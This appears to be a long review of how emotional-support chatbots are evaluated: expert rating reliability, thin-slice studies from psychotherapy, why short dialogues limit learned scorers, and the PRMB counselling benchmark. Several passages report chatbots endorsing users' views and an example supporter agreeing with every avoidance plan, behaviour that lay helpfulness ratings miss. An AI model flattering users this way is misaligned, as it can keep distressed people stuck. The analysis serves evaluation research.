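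Expertise affected the ratings in this study. In one conversation, a supporter wrote that everyone wishes things were different, which the experts marked as dismissing the seeker's feelings. One crowdworker thought it validated them. In 48% of the conversations in the same dataset that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. Crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 qualities. So experts can be a better source of ratings than lay annotators, even when they disagree about the finer points.

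*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with three kinds of supportive behaviour. Suppose a seeker writes that a manager is trying to drive them out. A reply can comfort them (soothing), suggest another explanation for the manager's behaviour (reframing), or agree that the manager wants them gone (endorsing). Two raters from a university counselling program scored 60 replies by GPT-5.6. Their kappas were 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. With so few replies the estimates are rough, and the confidence interval for endorsing runs from 0.04 to 0.64. Chi and colleagues deliberately included replies with high and low levels of endorsing. A wide range usually raises agreement, so two experts might agree even less on a typical set of replies.

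The psychiatrists probably agreed so much less in part because their questions were different. Kumar and Chi mostly asked whether, or how strongly, a supporter had done something, while several of the psychiatrists' questions were about how good or how dangerous a reply was. The material probably mattered too. All 360 replies came from capable chatbots, whereas Kumar's conversations had human supporters from Reddit and paid research platforms, who presumably varied more. When replies are alike, the intraclass correlation falls even if the raters are just as careful, and someone comparing two good chatbots today faces much the same problem. The choice of statistic doesn't explain the gap, since kappa with quadratic weights and the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation usually give similar values.

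Asking experts about more qualities doesn't necessarily yield more information. The psychiatrists' scores for severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, so the psychiatrists hardly treated the two as separate questions. Psychiatrist B's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90 and psychiatrist C's only 0.05, which suggests that the two understood these factors differently. In Kumar's data, eight of the nine qualities in one scheme, including feeling "understood", "validated" and "affirmed", overlapped so much that rating them separately added little.

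All of these studies except part of Kumar's used single replies or short exchanges. In *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025), Vu, Tan and colleagues had two psychotherapists rate 35 complete synthetic therapy dialogues, each at least 15 turns long. The intraclass correlation was 0.45, higher than the psychiatrists' but still only moderate. Vu and colleagues note that their experts came from different schools of therapy.

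### How unreliable ratings limit a scorer

If experts disagree, even an excellent scorer will seem to perform poorly against them. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904. His attenuation formula treats each measurement as a true value plus random error, and defines its reliability $R$ as the share of its variation that comes from the true values. The correlation that a researcher observes between two measures is then

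$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

A scorer that measured the underlying quality perfectly would have a true correlation and a reliability of 1. If a single expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.30, about the best the psychiatrists managed, even that scorer's observed correlation with those ratings can be at most √0.30, or about 0.55.

Averaging several experts raises this ceiling because their random errors partly cancel out. At a reliability of 0.30, true differences account for 30 of every 100 units of variation in one expert's ratings and error for the other 70. In the mean of three experts, the 30 units remain but the error shrinks to 70/3, or 23.3. The reliability of the mean is therefore 30/53.3, or 0.56, and the ceiling rises to √0.56, or 0.75. In general, for the mean of $k$ raters,

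$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

The table applies the formula to the reliabilities that Jafari and colleagues report for each factor.

| Factor | Reliability, one psychiatrist | Ceiling | Reliability, mean of three | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 0.29 | 0.223 | 0.47 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.40 | 0.366 | 0.60 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.43 | 0.406 | 0.64 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.45 | 0.434 | 0.66 |
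| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.45 | 0.435 | 0.66 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.51 | 0.507 | 0.71 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.52 | 0.532 | 0.73 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.54 | 0.556 | 0.75 |

Like ESC-RANK's accuracy, a scorer's correlation with experts is hard to interpret without knowing how reliable the experts' ratings are. In *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings of 60 support dialogues with those of licensed therapists. The correlation was 0.413 for overall support, and ranged from 0.198 for variety of expression to 0.778 for drawing on relevant experiences. Kim and colleagues don't report how closely the therapists agreed with each other. If the therapists' overall ratings had a reliability of 0.30, a correlation of 0.413 would imply a true correlation of 0.75, which is quite good. If their reliability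 were 0.80, it would imply only 0.46.

The formula also explains an odd result in the study by Chi and colleagues. On endorsing, two LLM judges reached kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 with the mean of the two experts' ratings, while the experts reached only 0.40 with each other. The mean is an easier target because it contains less random error than either expert's own ratings. As Chi and colleagues point out, these figures don't show that the judges outperformed the experts.

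However, the formula assumes that errors are random, and the psychiatrists' disagreements often weren't. A consistent difference in strictness lowers the reliabilities in the table but doesn't affect correlations. In the invented example from earlier, the generous scorer and the expert had an intraclass correlation of 0.62, which would give a ceiling of 0.79, but their actual correlation was 1. Some of the ceilings in the table are therefore probably too low.

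A scorer can also exceed the ceiling by learning one expert's standard. C wanted a reminder that the user was talking to an AI, which is easy to detect in a text. A model trained on C's ratings could learn to detect this reminder and reach a correlation with C well above 0.29, but its scores might be no use to someone who shares A's view.

Errors that all the experts share, such as a tendency to overrate warm wording, make the reliability look high. Adding more raters of the same kind doesn't correct these errors, because it only brings the average rating closer to the typical opinion of such experts.

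The reliability of expert ratings may also vary between chatbots. The psychiatrists disagreed more about boundaries in GPT-5's replies than in any other model's. Their ratings were on average 0.921 from the mean for GPT-5, compared with 0.758 for Grok-4. A ceiling estimated from one chatbot's replies may therefore not apply to its successor.

### Averaging experts or modelling their differences

Jafari and colleagues object to averaging the psychiatrists' ratings. When A gives a reply a 4 and C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which is neither psychiatrist's judgement. A scorer trained on both ratings with squared error would learn to predict the same 3 unless its input identified the rater. They also think more discussion between the experts is unlikely to help. It would presuppose a correct answer, and B said in the interview, "There's no blood test for a good response." The psychiatrists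 had also already discussed the scales, and further discussion might produce conformity rather than better judgement.

Jafari and colleagues propose that experts state their clinical outlook before they start rating, and that developers keep the ratings from each outlook separate instead of averaging them all. The developer of a crisis service could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits that service. Strong disagreement about a reply would be a reason for caution or human review. The researchers still accept averaging for qualities on which experts agree well enough.

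Most researchers combine their experts' ratings. Chi and colleagues used the mean, Kumar and colleagues the median, and Vu and colleagues a majority vote. There are good practical reasons to do this. Combining ratings removes random slips and gives someone choosing between two chatbots the single answer they need. Modelling experts separately requires enough ratings from each, and with one expert per outlook the model would learn the person's habits along with the outlook. The developer would still have to decide whose scores to follow, which is especially difficult for a general chatbot because, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge, its next user could be casually curious or in acute crisis.

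Kumar and colleagues instead treat low agreement as a sign that a question may be too ambiguous and need refining. The boundaries factor could be refined in this way. A and C disagree on whether a reply has to state that it comes from an AI, but they would presumably agree on whether it does. If the rubric asked only whether the reply includes that statement, a scorer could learn to answer reliably, and the developer could decide openly how much the statement should count. Differences in strictness are also fairly easy to handle, by subtracting each expert's average before combining the ratings. Keeping the experts' ratings separate is most useful for the disagreements that remain after both steps, such as whether a harmless but unhelpful reply deserves a pass.

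### Do higher ratings mean that seekers benefit?

Even experts who agreed perfectly could be rewarding the wrong things. In one of Kumar's datasets, the people seeking support (seekers) also rated how far they felt understood, validated and so on. On the six qualities with such ratings, crowdworkers' scores matched the seekers' better (median kappa 0.33) than the experts' did (0.11). Kumar and colleagues caution that seekers and crowdworkers may both have been generous out of politeness, which would inflate their agreement. But the experts' agreement with seekers was close to chance, so expert ratings are a poor substitute for asking seekers whether they felt understood.

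Another experiment by Chi and colleagues suggests that relying on users' opinions has its own risks. GPT-5.6 replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts as a friend, as a therapist, and with no assigned role. Both roles made the replies more soothing. Compared with its replies without a role, the model endorsed the user's view more and reframed it less as a friend, and did the reverse as a therapist. Ninety-four American adults then each compared the three replies to one post. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the friend's and the therapist's replies almost equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78). By majority vote, they noticed only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsing that both experts had marked. A developer who looked only at helpfulness ratings would therefore not notice that a new version of a chatbot had started agreeing with everything its users believed.

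That matters only if endorsing does harm, which Chi and colleagues didn't measure. They suspect it can keep people stuck in a distressing interpretation of events, but note that agreement is sometimes appropriate, for instance when someone really has been treated unfairly. The 94 adults were also judging replies to strangers, and people in distress might react differently. The experts noticed something that lay raters often missed, but the experiment can't show whether it affected seekers.

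Seekers' reports of their own distress come closer to measuring benefit than expert ratings do. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read conversations from ESConv and predict how distressed the seekers said they were afterwards. The Spearman correlation between predictions and reports was 0.345. The model was exactly right 46.6% of the time, compared with 43.5% for always answering 2, but its mean squared error was higher (0.875 compared with 0.768). It could roughly rank the conversations but predicted the actual ratings poorly. Training a smaller model, Llama 3, on such reports didn't produce a higher correlation (0.330). One reason may be that seekers felt better after most ESConv conversations, which leaves less variation to predict.

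This test was of language models, and experts might read the same conversations better. It also measured predictions of distress rather than ratings of quality. But it gives some reason to doubt that a transcript reveals much about how the seeker felt at the end.

### What psychotherapy research adds

Psychotherapy researchers have compared expert ratings directly with outcomes, although for courses of treatment with human therapists rather than single support conversations. Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, combined 62 studies in which trained raters scored real sessions and researchers measured how patients were doing after treatment. Adherence, meaning whether therapists used the prescribed methods, was not significantly related to outcome. Competence, meaning how skilfully they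 used them, correlated with outcome at 0.17, accounting for about 3% of the variation.

Even that small correlation appeared only in studies whose analysis ignored which patients shared a therapist. Some therapists get better results for reasons besides technique, such as interpersonal skill, and an analysis that ignores this can wrongly attribute their results to technique. Earlier reviews disagree. Power and colleagues cite one from 2010 that found a non-significant correlation of 0.07, and one from 2014, based on seven studies of cognitive behavioural therapy, that found 0.24 overall and 0.38 for depression.

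Unreliable ratings probably hide part of the relationship between competence and outcomes. If the competence ratings had a reliability of 0.5 and the outcome measures 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.17 would imply a true one of 0.27. Patients also affect how well a therapist appears to perform, so *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (2024) recommends rating several sessions to measure competence dependably. Heo and colleagues saw a similar effect when they paired chatbots with cooperative seekers.

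The relationship between patient and therapist predicts outcome somewhat better than technical skill does. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients. It found a correlation of 0.278 between outcome and the alliance, which is roughly how well patient and therapist work together and whether they agree on what the therapy is for. That correlation accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcome. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) found almost the same correlation, 0.28, for therapists' empathy across 82 samples. Neither correlation proves that a good relationship causes improvement, since patients who are already getting better may also think more highly of their therapist.

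These results are more encouraging for expert ratings than those from the psychiatrists, who rated one reply at a time with a new rubric. The link between alliance and outcome was similar whether clients, therapists or outside observers rated the alliance. Flückiger and colleagues also report that observers using the established scales tend to reach an inter-rater reliability of about 0.8. So trained raters can agree on something as broad as the quality of a relationship, at least when they have a well-tested scale and enough of the therapy to judge.

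Outside observers may even have an advantage over the therapist in the room. *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* (2025) studied young people in mental health and addiction treatment and found that therapists who generally reported strong alliances were no more likely than others to have clients who felt the same (r = −0.01).

Counting supportive behaviours is a weaker approach than judging the relationship as a whole. Many counsellors learn to use empathic reflections, which restate the client's feelings in the counsellor's own words. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) found virtually no relation across 43 samples between the presence of these reflections and how well the session or treatment went. Elliott and colleagues argue that what matters is when and how the therapist offers a reflection,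 and whether they adjust when the client disagrees. A rubric that gives credit for each reflection, much as ESC-Eval's gives credit for the number of suggestions, may therefore produce consistent ratings that have little to do with whether the client benefits. Raters also need to see the client's response to judge whether the therapist adjusted to it.

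## What can a short stretch of conversation show, and what can it not?

Rating whole psychotherapy sessions is slow. Yirmiya, Marjoribanks and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing mentalization in practice*, report that trained raters took about 65 minutes to rate an individual session of about 50 minutes. Many researchers therefore give raters only an excerpt, often called a thin slice, and some have compared the results with ratings of the full session. These comparisons are the best evidence that a short stretch of conversation can be enough for some purposes.

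### What raters can judge from part of a session

The most encouraging results come from motivational interviewing, a counselling style in which the counsellor helps people find their own reasons to change, such as to drink less. In *Rating motivational interviewing fidelity from thin slices* (2018), Caperton, Atkins and Imel used sessions averaging 28 minutes, in which coders had labelled what the therapist said. About a third of a session, or eight to nine minutes drawn at random, gave nearly the same results as the whole session. Murphy and Hall (2021), who review such comparisons in *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, count the study among those that support short samples.

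*Representative Comparative Thin-Slice Research Studies*, the appendix to that review, lists what Caperton and colleagues measured: open questions, complex reflections (which add meaning to what the client said), the ratio of reflections to questions, and responses consistent with the method. These measures help explain the result because the behaviors they track can occur many times in a session. A therapist who asks mostly open questions in one part will probably do so in another, so a sample gives a good estimate of the whole.

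Two other studies of motivational sessions in Murphy and Hall's review had similar but less uniform results. Carcone and colleagues took one- or two-minute excerpts from different parts of 20- to 30-minute sessions. Six two-minute excerpts represented the session well enough overall, and four did only slightly worse, but the results varied considerably between the behaviours they counted. Klonek and colleagues found that a single five-minute excerpt was adequate for five of seven measures, though ten minutes was better. Their five-minute excerpts worked best when taken after the first five minutes of the session.

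Short samples are already standard practice in this field. To check whether a counsellor is following motivational interviewing, raters usually listen once to a 20-minute segment and score it with the measure described in CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*. CASAA, an addiction research centre at the University of New Mexico, acknowledges that such a brief measure has to leave out important parts of the process, such as "client change talk", meaning what clients say in favour of changing. The standard measure therefore covers the counsellor's technique better than the client's response.

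Studies of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) have tested broader judgements of skill. Weck, Bohn and colleagues (2011), in *Assessment of adherence and competence in cognitive therapy*, had four raters judge 34 sessions, using either the middle section or the entire session. The intraclass correlation between raters for overall judgements from the middle section was 0.81 for adherence to the prescribed methods and 0.71 for competence. These judgements correlated with therapy outcome at 0.55 and 0.45, and ratings of entire sessions did about equally well. With 34 sessions, though, the 95% confidence interval around 0.55 runs from roughly 0.26 to 0.75, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between middle-section and entire-session ratings. Raters agreed better on specific aspects of adherence and competence when they had the entire session.

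Alfonsson, Karvelas and colleagues (2022), in *A new short version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale Revised (CTSR-4)*, instead took five minutes each from the start, middle and end of 50 recorded sessions. Experienced psychotherapists rated each 15-minute sample on four broad items, which combined the twelve items of a standard scale. Two other experts had already rated the full sessions on all twelve. The intraclass correlation between each psychotherapist's ratings and the experts' was high, ranging from 0.71 to 0.88 on the four items. The psychotherapists agreed less with each other (0.64 to 0.79).

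There is reason to be careful with this result because all the recordings came from six therapists, who each appeared about eight times on average. If some therapists were consistently better than others, 15 minutes would be enough to pick up that difference, even if they revealed little about why one session was better than another by the same therapist. ESC-RANK's test had a similar weakness because the same chatbots appeared repeatedly.

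The other reason is that raters may be reporting one general impression on every item. Alfonsson and colleagues note that the original twelve items tend to receive very similar scores. The *Assessment of Core CBT Skills (ACCS) User Manual* (Muse, McManus and colleagues, 2014) warns raters about this halo effect, in which an overall opinion of the therapist influences the score on every item. A general impression forms quickly, so scores that mostly reflect it would change little if the recording were shortened. Such scores are useful to someone who wants only a general impression, but less so to someone who wants to know whether the therapist handled the end of the session well.

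### What excerpts leave out

Homework, the tasks a CBT therapist sets for the client to do between sessions, is the clearest example of a skill an excerpt can miss. Alfonsson and colleagues cite another study led by Weck, in which raters judged general competence fairly accurately from the start, middle or end of a session but had more difficulty with specific skills and could not assess homework from the opening. Alfonsson and colleagues took excerpts from all three parts partly to avoid this problem. However, they merged homework with other skills into a single item, so their results don't show how well raters could judge it separately.

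Rating pacing requires even more of the recording. In Miller's *CTRS R and CBT Checklist* (2022), the item on pacing and use of time covers whether the therapist left enough time for setting an agenda, for the intervention, and for feedback and planning, and whether the session finished within 40 to 60 minutes. A rater can't judge either from ten minutes in the middle. The manual by Muse and colleagues, which also includes items on pace and on reviewing homework, instructs raters to listen to the entire session before scoring any item.

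Some scales also assess what a therapist failed to do. Yirmiya and colleagues tested one for mentalization-based treatment, a therapy that helps people understand their own and others' behaviour in terms of thoughts and feelings. Raters score several areas of the therapist's work and the session's overall structure. They can then raise or lower an area's score by up to one point for how skilfully the therapist intervened, including the timing. They can also subtract up to a point from the session's score if the therapist neglected something the patient needed, or add half a point if the therapist had a good reason to leave it alone. Raters cannot give the penalty for neglect from an excerpt, because the therapist may have dealt with the matter earlier or later in the session.

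These judgements are harder to obtain but can still be reliable. For the structure of a session, Yirmiya and colleagues estimated a single rater's reliability at 0.85 in 22 individual sessions and 0.49 in 104 group sessions. The figure for individual sessions is well above any that the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues achieved with single replies. Experts can therefore agree on a quality that exists only at the level of the whole session. The comparison doesn't prove that longer material makes raters agree, because the session raters knew this kind of therapy well and shared a model of what a good session looks like.

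Any kind of excerpt can easily miss rare events. A randomly placed excerpt covering a third of a session will contain a given one-off event only about a third of the time. Murphy and Hall therefore advise researchers to consider how often a behaviour occurs before relying on short samples. They also describe a study in which James and colleagues recorded mothers playing with their deaf children for 18 minutes. Three-minute excerpts did not represent the full recordings, and the researchers said they would have reached considerably different conclusions from the excerpts.

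### Why a five-turn dialogue differs from an excerpt

Caperton and colleagues drew their excerpts from full-length sessions, so across many excerpts a rater hears people early in a session, in the middle and near the end. A five-turn dialogue always begins with the seeker's first message, so even a very large collection of them would not include a twelfth turn. Even if eight minutes of a session can stand for 28, then, these studies don't support training a scorer on five-turn dialogues in place of fifteen-turn ones.

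These short dialogues consist largely of openings and endings. Murphy and Hall report that in several studies of social interaction, excerpts from the middle generally matched the whole better than excerpts from the beginning or end. The raters in *Disseminating skills to carers of people with eating disorders*, a study of coaches for patients' families, heard a random 20-minute segment that deliberately excluded the first and last five minutes. A similar cut would leave very little of a five-turn dialogue.

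The shortness of a five-turn dialogue also changes what good support requires. A therapist ten minutes into an hour-long session can ask another question and still have time to use the answer, but asking it in the third of five turns may leave too little time to help.

Finally, Caperton and colleagues could compare each excerpt with the session it came from, but a dialogue that ended after five turns has no full session to compare it with. To find out whether its score would have changed if it had gone on longer, a researcher would have to continue the conversation and have someone rate the result.

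Training a scorer on random five-turn excerpts from long conversations would solve part of the problem, because some excerpts would include late turns. A thirty-turn conversation contains 26 such excerpts, and one that starts at turn 14 might show how the supporter treats a seeker who has already turned down two suggestions. But the scorer still couldn't learn how those turns relate to turns outside the excerpt.

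### The argument that late events require extrapolation

Madani and Srihari's objection that ESC-RANK's training dialogues were too short can be spelled out as an argument:

1. A scorer can learn only from differences that are present in its training data.
2. Five-turn dialogues contain few of the events that happen late in a conversation.
3. So a scorer trained on them has to extrapolate when it rates late events.

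The first premise is easiest to check in a very simple scorer, which adds up features of a dialogue, each multiplied by a weight. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the supporter in dialogue $i$ forgets something the seeker said more than ten turns earlier, and 0 otherwise, and let $w$ be the weight on this feature. With squared error, the loss changes with $w$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{s}_i - s_i)\,x_i$$

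In a five-turn dialogue $x_i$ is always 0, so the whole sum is 0 and training doesn't change the weight, whatever the annotators thought of forgetful supporters. Even after training on a million short dialogues, the scorer's weight for this kind of forgetting would still have its starting value.

The premise is too strong for real scorers; more accurately, short dialogues provide no direct feedback on long-range events. A language model has no separate weight for forgetting something after ten turns. It uses the same weights for many purposes, and it has already learned from a great deal of long text before being trained as a scorer. If annotators gave low ratings to supporters who contradicted something from two turns earlier, the scorer might also give low ratings when the gap is fifteen turns. Its treatment of long-range events depends on what carries over from shorter ones, and the training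 data can't show whether it carries over correctly.

The second premise depends on what counts as late. If "late" means after turn 5, five-turn dialogues contain no late events. But some things that usually happen late in a long conversation, such as advice and goodbyes, also occur in short ones. ESC-RANK could have learned something about both, though perhaps not about how they look in an unhurried conversation. Other events need more than five turns, such as a supporter making the same suggestion a sixth time or forgetting something said more than four turns earlier. A supporter might regain an offended seeker's trust within five turns, but only if the offence came almost immediately.

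If the revised premises hold, the conclusion follows, but a scorer that extrapolates can still be right. The research on excerpts suggests where extrapolation might work. Someone who asks open questions or writes warmly in the first five turns may well continue to do so, and a warm message looks much the same in turn 4 as in turn 14. A scorer that learned to recognise warmth in short dialogues therefore has a reasonable chance of recognising it in long ones. It is less likely to be right where the standard changes during the conversation. For example, an open question is welcome in turn 2 but may be exasperating in turn 14, after the seeker has answered a dozen others.

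Collecting ratings of late events may also take more than making the dialogues longer. Couturier, Kimber and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing fidelity to family-based treatment*, studied eight therapists treating young people with eating disorders. An expert's ratings seemed to match those of the other raters best for the first session and less well as treatment went on. The researchers suggest that the first session is easiest to rate because the treatment prescribes it most closely. The study was small and compared whole sessions, not turns, but something similar could happen within a support conversation. Almost everyone agrees that the supporter should begin by finding out what is wrong, while the right move in turn 15 depends on everything said before it.

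### The same ten replies in two orders

Some researchers score conversations by rating each reply and averaging the scores. If the rater sees each reply on its own, this method can miss the effect of the order of the replies, as an invented example shows. A seeker's sister has stopped answering her calls, and the supporter sends ten replies, of which five are questions or reflections and five are advice. In one conversation the supporter listens first, and in the other the same replies appear with the advice first. A rater scores each reply from 1 to 5, first in isolation and then in each conversation after reading the turns before it.

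| Supporter's reply | Rated in isolation | Listening first: turn | Rated with history | Advice first: turn | Rated with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what happened | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Asks how long it has gone on | 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Reflects the seeker's hurt | 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Asks what she has already tried | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Sums up and checks the summary | 3 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
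| Suggests writing a letter | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Suggests what the letter could say | 3 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Suggests asking a relative to help | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Suggests waiting before another call | 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Suggests a plan in case she gets no answer | 4 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 3.8 | | 4.0 | | 2.4 |

Rated in isolation, the replies average 3.8 in both conversations, and no other outcome is possible. If $q(u_t)$ is the rating of the reply in turn $t$ and $\pi$ is any reordering of the ten turns, then

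$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10} q(u_{\pi(t)}) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10} q(u_t)$$

because the order in which one adds numbers doesn't affect their sum. More accurate ratings would not help, and neither would more raters. The lowest rating, the median and the share of replies below 3 are also the same in both conversations.

Giving later replies more weight gives the two conversations different scores, but ranks them in the wrong order. If each reply's weight equals its turn number, the conversation that starts with listening scores 3.69 and the one that starts with advice scores 3.87. The second scores higher because its questions and reflections come last, and those replies have slightly higher ratings in isolation.

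Counting which kind of reply follows which isn't much better. Ten replies have nine steps between them. In both conversations, four steps go from listening to listening and four from advice to advice, so only the middle step differs. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Thin Slice Sampling for Parent–Infant Interactions* (Burgess, Costantini and colleagues, 2023) calculated similar step-by-step probabilities for parents playing with their babies, and compared excerpts of one to four minutes with the full five. The share of the recording that researchers needed varied considerably between behaviours. Such probabilities describe what tends to follow what, but not whether it happened at the beginning or the end.

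The example is artificial in that a real seeker would respond differently to advice that came before any question, perhaps by objecting that the supporter doesn't know the situation yet. A scorer that saw only the seeker's latest message might pick up some of any annoyance in it. The example proves that averaging isolated ratings discards order, but can't show how often this would change a comparison between real chatbots.

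A scorer can be given the conversation's history, as the rater in the table was. The averages are then 4.0 and 2.4, so averaging no longer hides the difference. Feng's students also preferred advice that came after questions about the problem, though less strongly. The scorer needs every turn up to the advice, because it couldn't tell from only the last two or three whether the supporter had asked the right questions earlier.

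ESC-RANK receives the whole dialogue, so the flaw in averaging isolated ratings doesn't apply to it. Five turns are also enough to show hasty advice, so ESC-RANK could have learned to penalise it from its training dialogues if the annotators had marked it down. The obstacle here was that the rubric had no item for exploring the problem first. ESC-Eval could have added one without lengthening the dialogues.

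### A disclosure forgotten after fifteen turns

More history is needed when the supporter's mistake depends on something said much earlier. Suppose a seeker mentions in turn 3 that he has been sober for eight months, and the conversation then moves on to his divorce and loneliness. In turn 18, the supporter suggests that he call an old friend and meet for a beer.

On its own, this is a sensible suggestion for a lonely person, and it still looks sensible to someone who has read turns 13 to 17. A rater needs to see the messages at turns 3 and 18 to recognize the mistake, and the shortest continuous excerpt containing both is sixteen turns long. No ten-turn excerpt can include both, so showing raters more excerpts of that length would not help.

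In principle, turns 3 and 18 alone would be enough, but someone would have to know to choose those two. A program could keep a list of important facts about the seeker and give it to the scorer with each new reply. It would have to identify a passing remark about sobriety in turn 3 as something that might matter fifteen turns later. If it left the remark out, the scorer would lack that information, just as a rater with a short excerpt would.

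Even if a scorer spots the mistake, the final score may barely change. If the scorer gives the other nineteen replies a 4 and this one a 1, the average falls only from 4.0 to 3.85. A more cheerful tone in three other replies could make up the difference. The scale that Yirmiya and colleagues tested reduces this dilution by averaging the areas first and then subtracting the penalty for a serious omission. A scorer for support conversations could treat a dangerous contradiction the same way.

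### Twenty acceptable replies that encourage avoidance

In the last case, no single reply is wrong. A seeker feels anxious about seeing his colleagues after an argument at work. He asks whether he could skip the team lunch, and the supporter says it's fine to look after himself. A few turns later he wonders about working from home on Friday, then about sending an email instead of calling, then about getting out of a presentation. Each time, the supporter kindly agrees that it would be a relief. After twenty turns, the seeker has a plan for avoiding everyone he works with. Clinicians generally expect such avoidance to keep anxiety going, because the person never finds out that the feared situation is bearable.

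Giving the scorer the history of each reply doesn't necessarily solve this problem. The twelfth reply is consistent with the first eleven and responds warmly to what the seeker just said. A scorer that judges only whether each reply is a good next step could approve all twenty. It would instead need to read all twenty turns and judge where the conversation as a whole is leading the seeker.

An excerpt would be more helpful here than with the forgotten disclosure, because the pattern runs through the whole conversation. Suppose a good supporter endorses some form of retreat in one reply out of three. A single such reply is then unremarkable. If replies were independent, five in a row would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time (1/3⁵). In practice, neighbouring replies often concern the same worry, so such runs would be more common. Five in a row could still give a rater good reason to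 be suspicious, but only the full conversation would show whether the supporter later helped the seeker plan his return.

Short training dialogues could make a scorer worse at this. If the conversation stopped after five turns, an annotator would see an anxious man who wanted to miss one lunch and a friend who was kind about it, and might reasonably give the friend high marks for empathy. A scorer trained on many such ratings would learn to reward this kind of reply, and could still reward it in turn 20.

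## How do learned scorers perform on long counselling?

*PRMB* comes closest to testing whether scorers extrapolate well to late turns in counselling. It tested how well 16 models could pick out good replies from six-session courses of cognitive behavioural therapy. Nine were general-purpose reward models, which give each reply a score, and seven were LLM judges.

### How the benchmark works

The developers collected 118 cases of six sessions each. Some came from the American Psychological Association's website and from textbooks, and others from DiaCBT, a collection of synthetic therapy dialogues. In each case, the first session is for gathering information and setting goals, the middle ones deal mostly with the client's thoughts and beliefs, and the last two are for preventing relapse and consolidating progress.

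The developers made 13,893 test items from these cases. Each item presents a moment in the therapy and several replies that the counsellor might give next. The scorer gets a summary of the earlier sessions, a summary of the current session so far, and only the most recent turns in full.

The correct answer is always the reply from the original case. Ten language models, instructed to include a subtle fault, wrote the wrong answers. The faults represent 21 kinds of bad experience that psychotherapy clients have reported, such as feeling judged or losing hope. The developers wanted faults that only an expert would notice, so they discarded obviously poor replies. They also removed replies that were much longer or shorter than real ones.

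Half of the items pair the original reply with one faulty reply. The other half are best-of-N tests, in which the scorer must rank one good reply above all four worse ones. Random guessing would be right on 50% of the pairs and 20% of the best-of-N items.

To check the answer key, three licensed practitioners chose the better reply in 200 of the pairs. They picked the original in 86%, 92% and 94% of cases. All three agreed in 84% of pairs, and the majority chose the original in 96%. These figures imply that all three preferred the original in 160 pairs, one dissented in 32, and all three preferred the reply with the planted fault in the remaining eight. So about one answer in 25 in the key is probably wrong, and even a perfect scorer would score below 100%.

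On average, two practitioners agreed on 89% of the pairs, which would be a kappa of about 0.79 if the two replies appeared in random order. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues agreed far less, but they rated single replies on a scale, which is harder than spotting which of two replies has a planted fault.

### Pairs and best-of-N tests

The table shows results for seven of the 16 models. The last column gives the score each model would get on the best-of-N items if it had to win four independent comparisons, each with the same chance of success as on the pairs.

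| Model | Type | Pairs | Best-of-N | Best-of-N if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 86% | 67% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | LLM judge | 78% | 73% | 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | LLM judge | 84% | 63% | 49% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 84% | 61% | 49% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 73% | 46% | 28% |
| InternLM2-1.8B-reward | Reward model | 70% | 40% | 25% |
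| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | LLM judge | 65% | 40% | 18% |
| Random guessing | | 50% | 20% | 6% |

The first model in the table, from the Allen Institute for AI, had the highest average across pairs and best-of-N items. On pairs, it matched the answer key about as often as the practitioner with the lowest agreement did. Its accuracy was 19 points lower on best-of-N items than on pairs, and the average gap across all 16 models was 23 points.

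*PRMB* treats this gap as a sign that pairs make scorers look better than they are. That is fair as practical advice, because a developer who uses a scorer to choose among many replies needs the best one to beat all the others. But most of the gap is arithmetic. If a scorer wins each comparison with probability $p$ and the four comparisons are independent, it wins all of them with probability

$$p^4 = 0.86^4 \approx 0.55$$

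or 56% with the unrounded accuracy. All 16 models did better than this formula predicts. The comparisons aren't really independent, because the same original reply takes part in all four, and a high score for it helps in every one. The drop from 86% to 67% is therefore no evidence that several faulty replies confuse a scorer. A reward model scores each reply separately, so the other replies can't affect its score at all.

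The practitioners didn't take the best-of-N test, so it is unclear how far 67% falls below expert level. They chose the original in 91% of pairs on average. At that rate, they would choose it in all four comparisons 68% of the time if the comparisons were independent. Their actual score would probably be higher, for the same reason that the models scored higher than the formula predicted.

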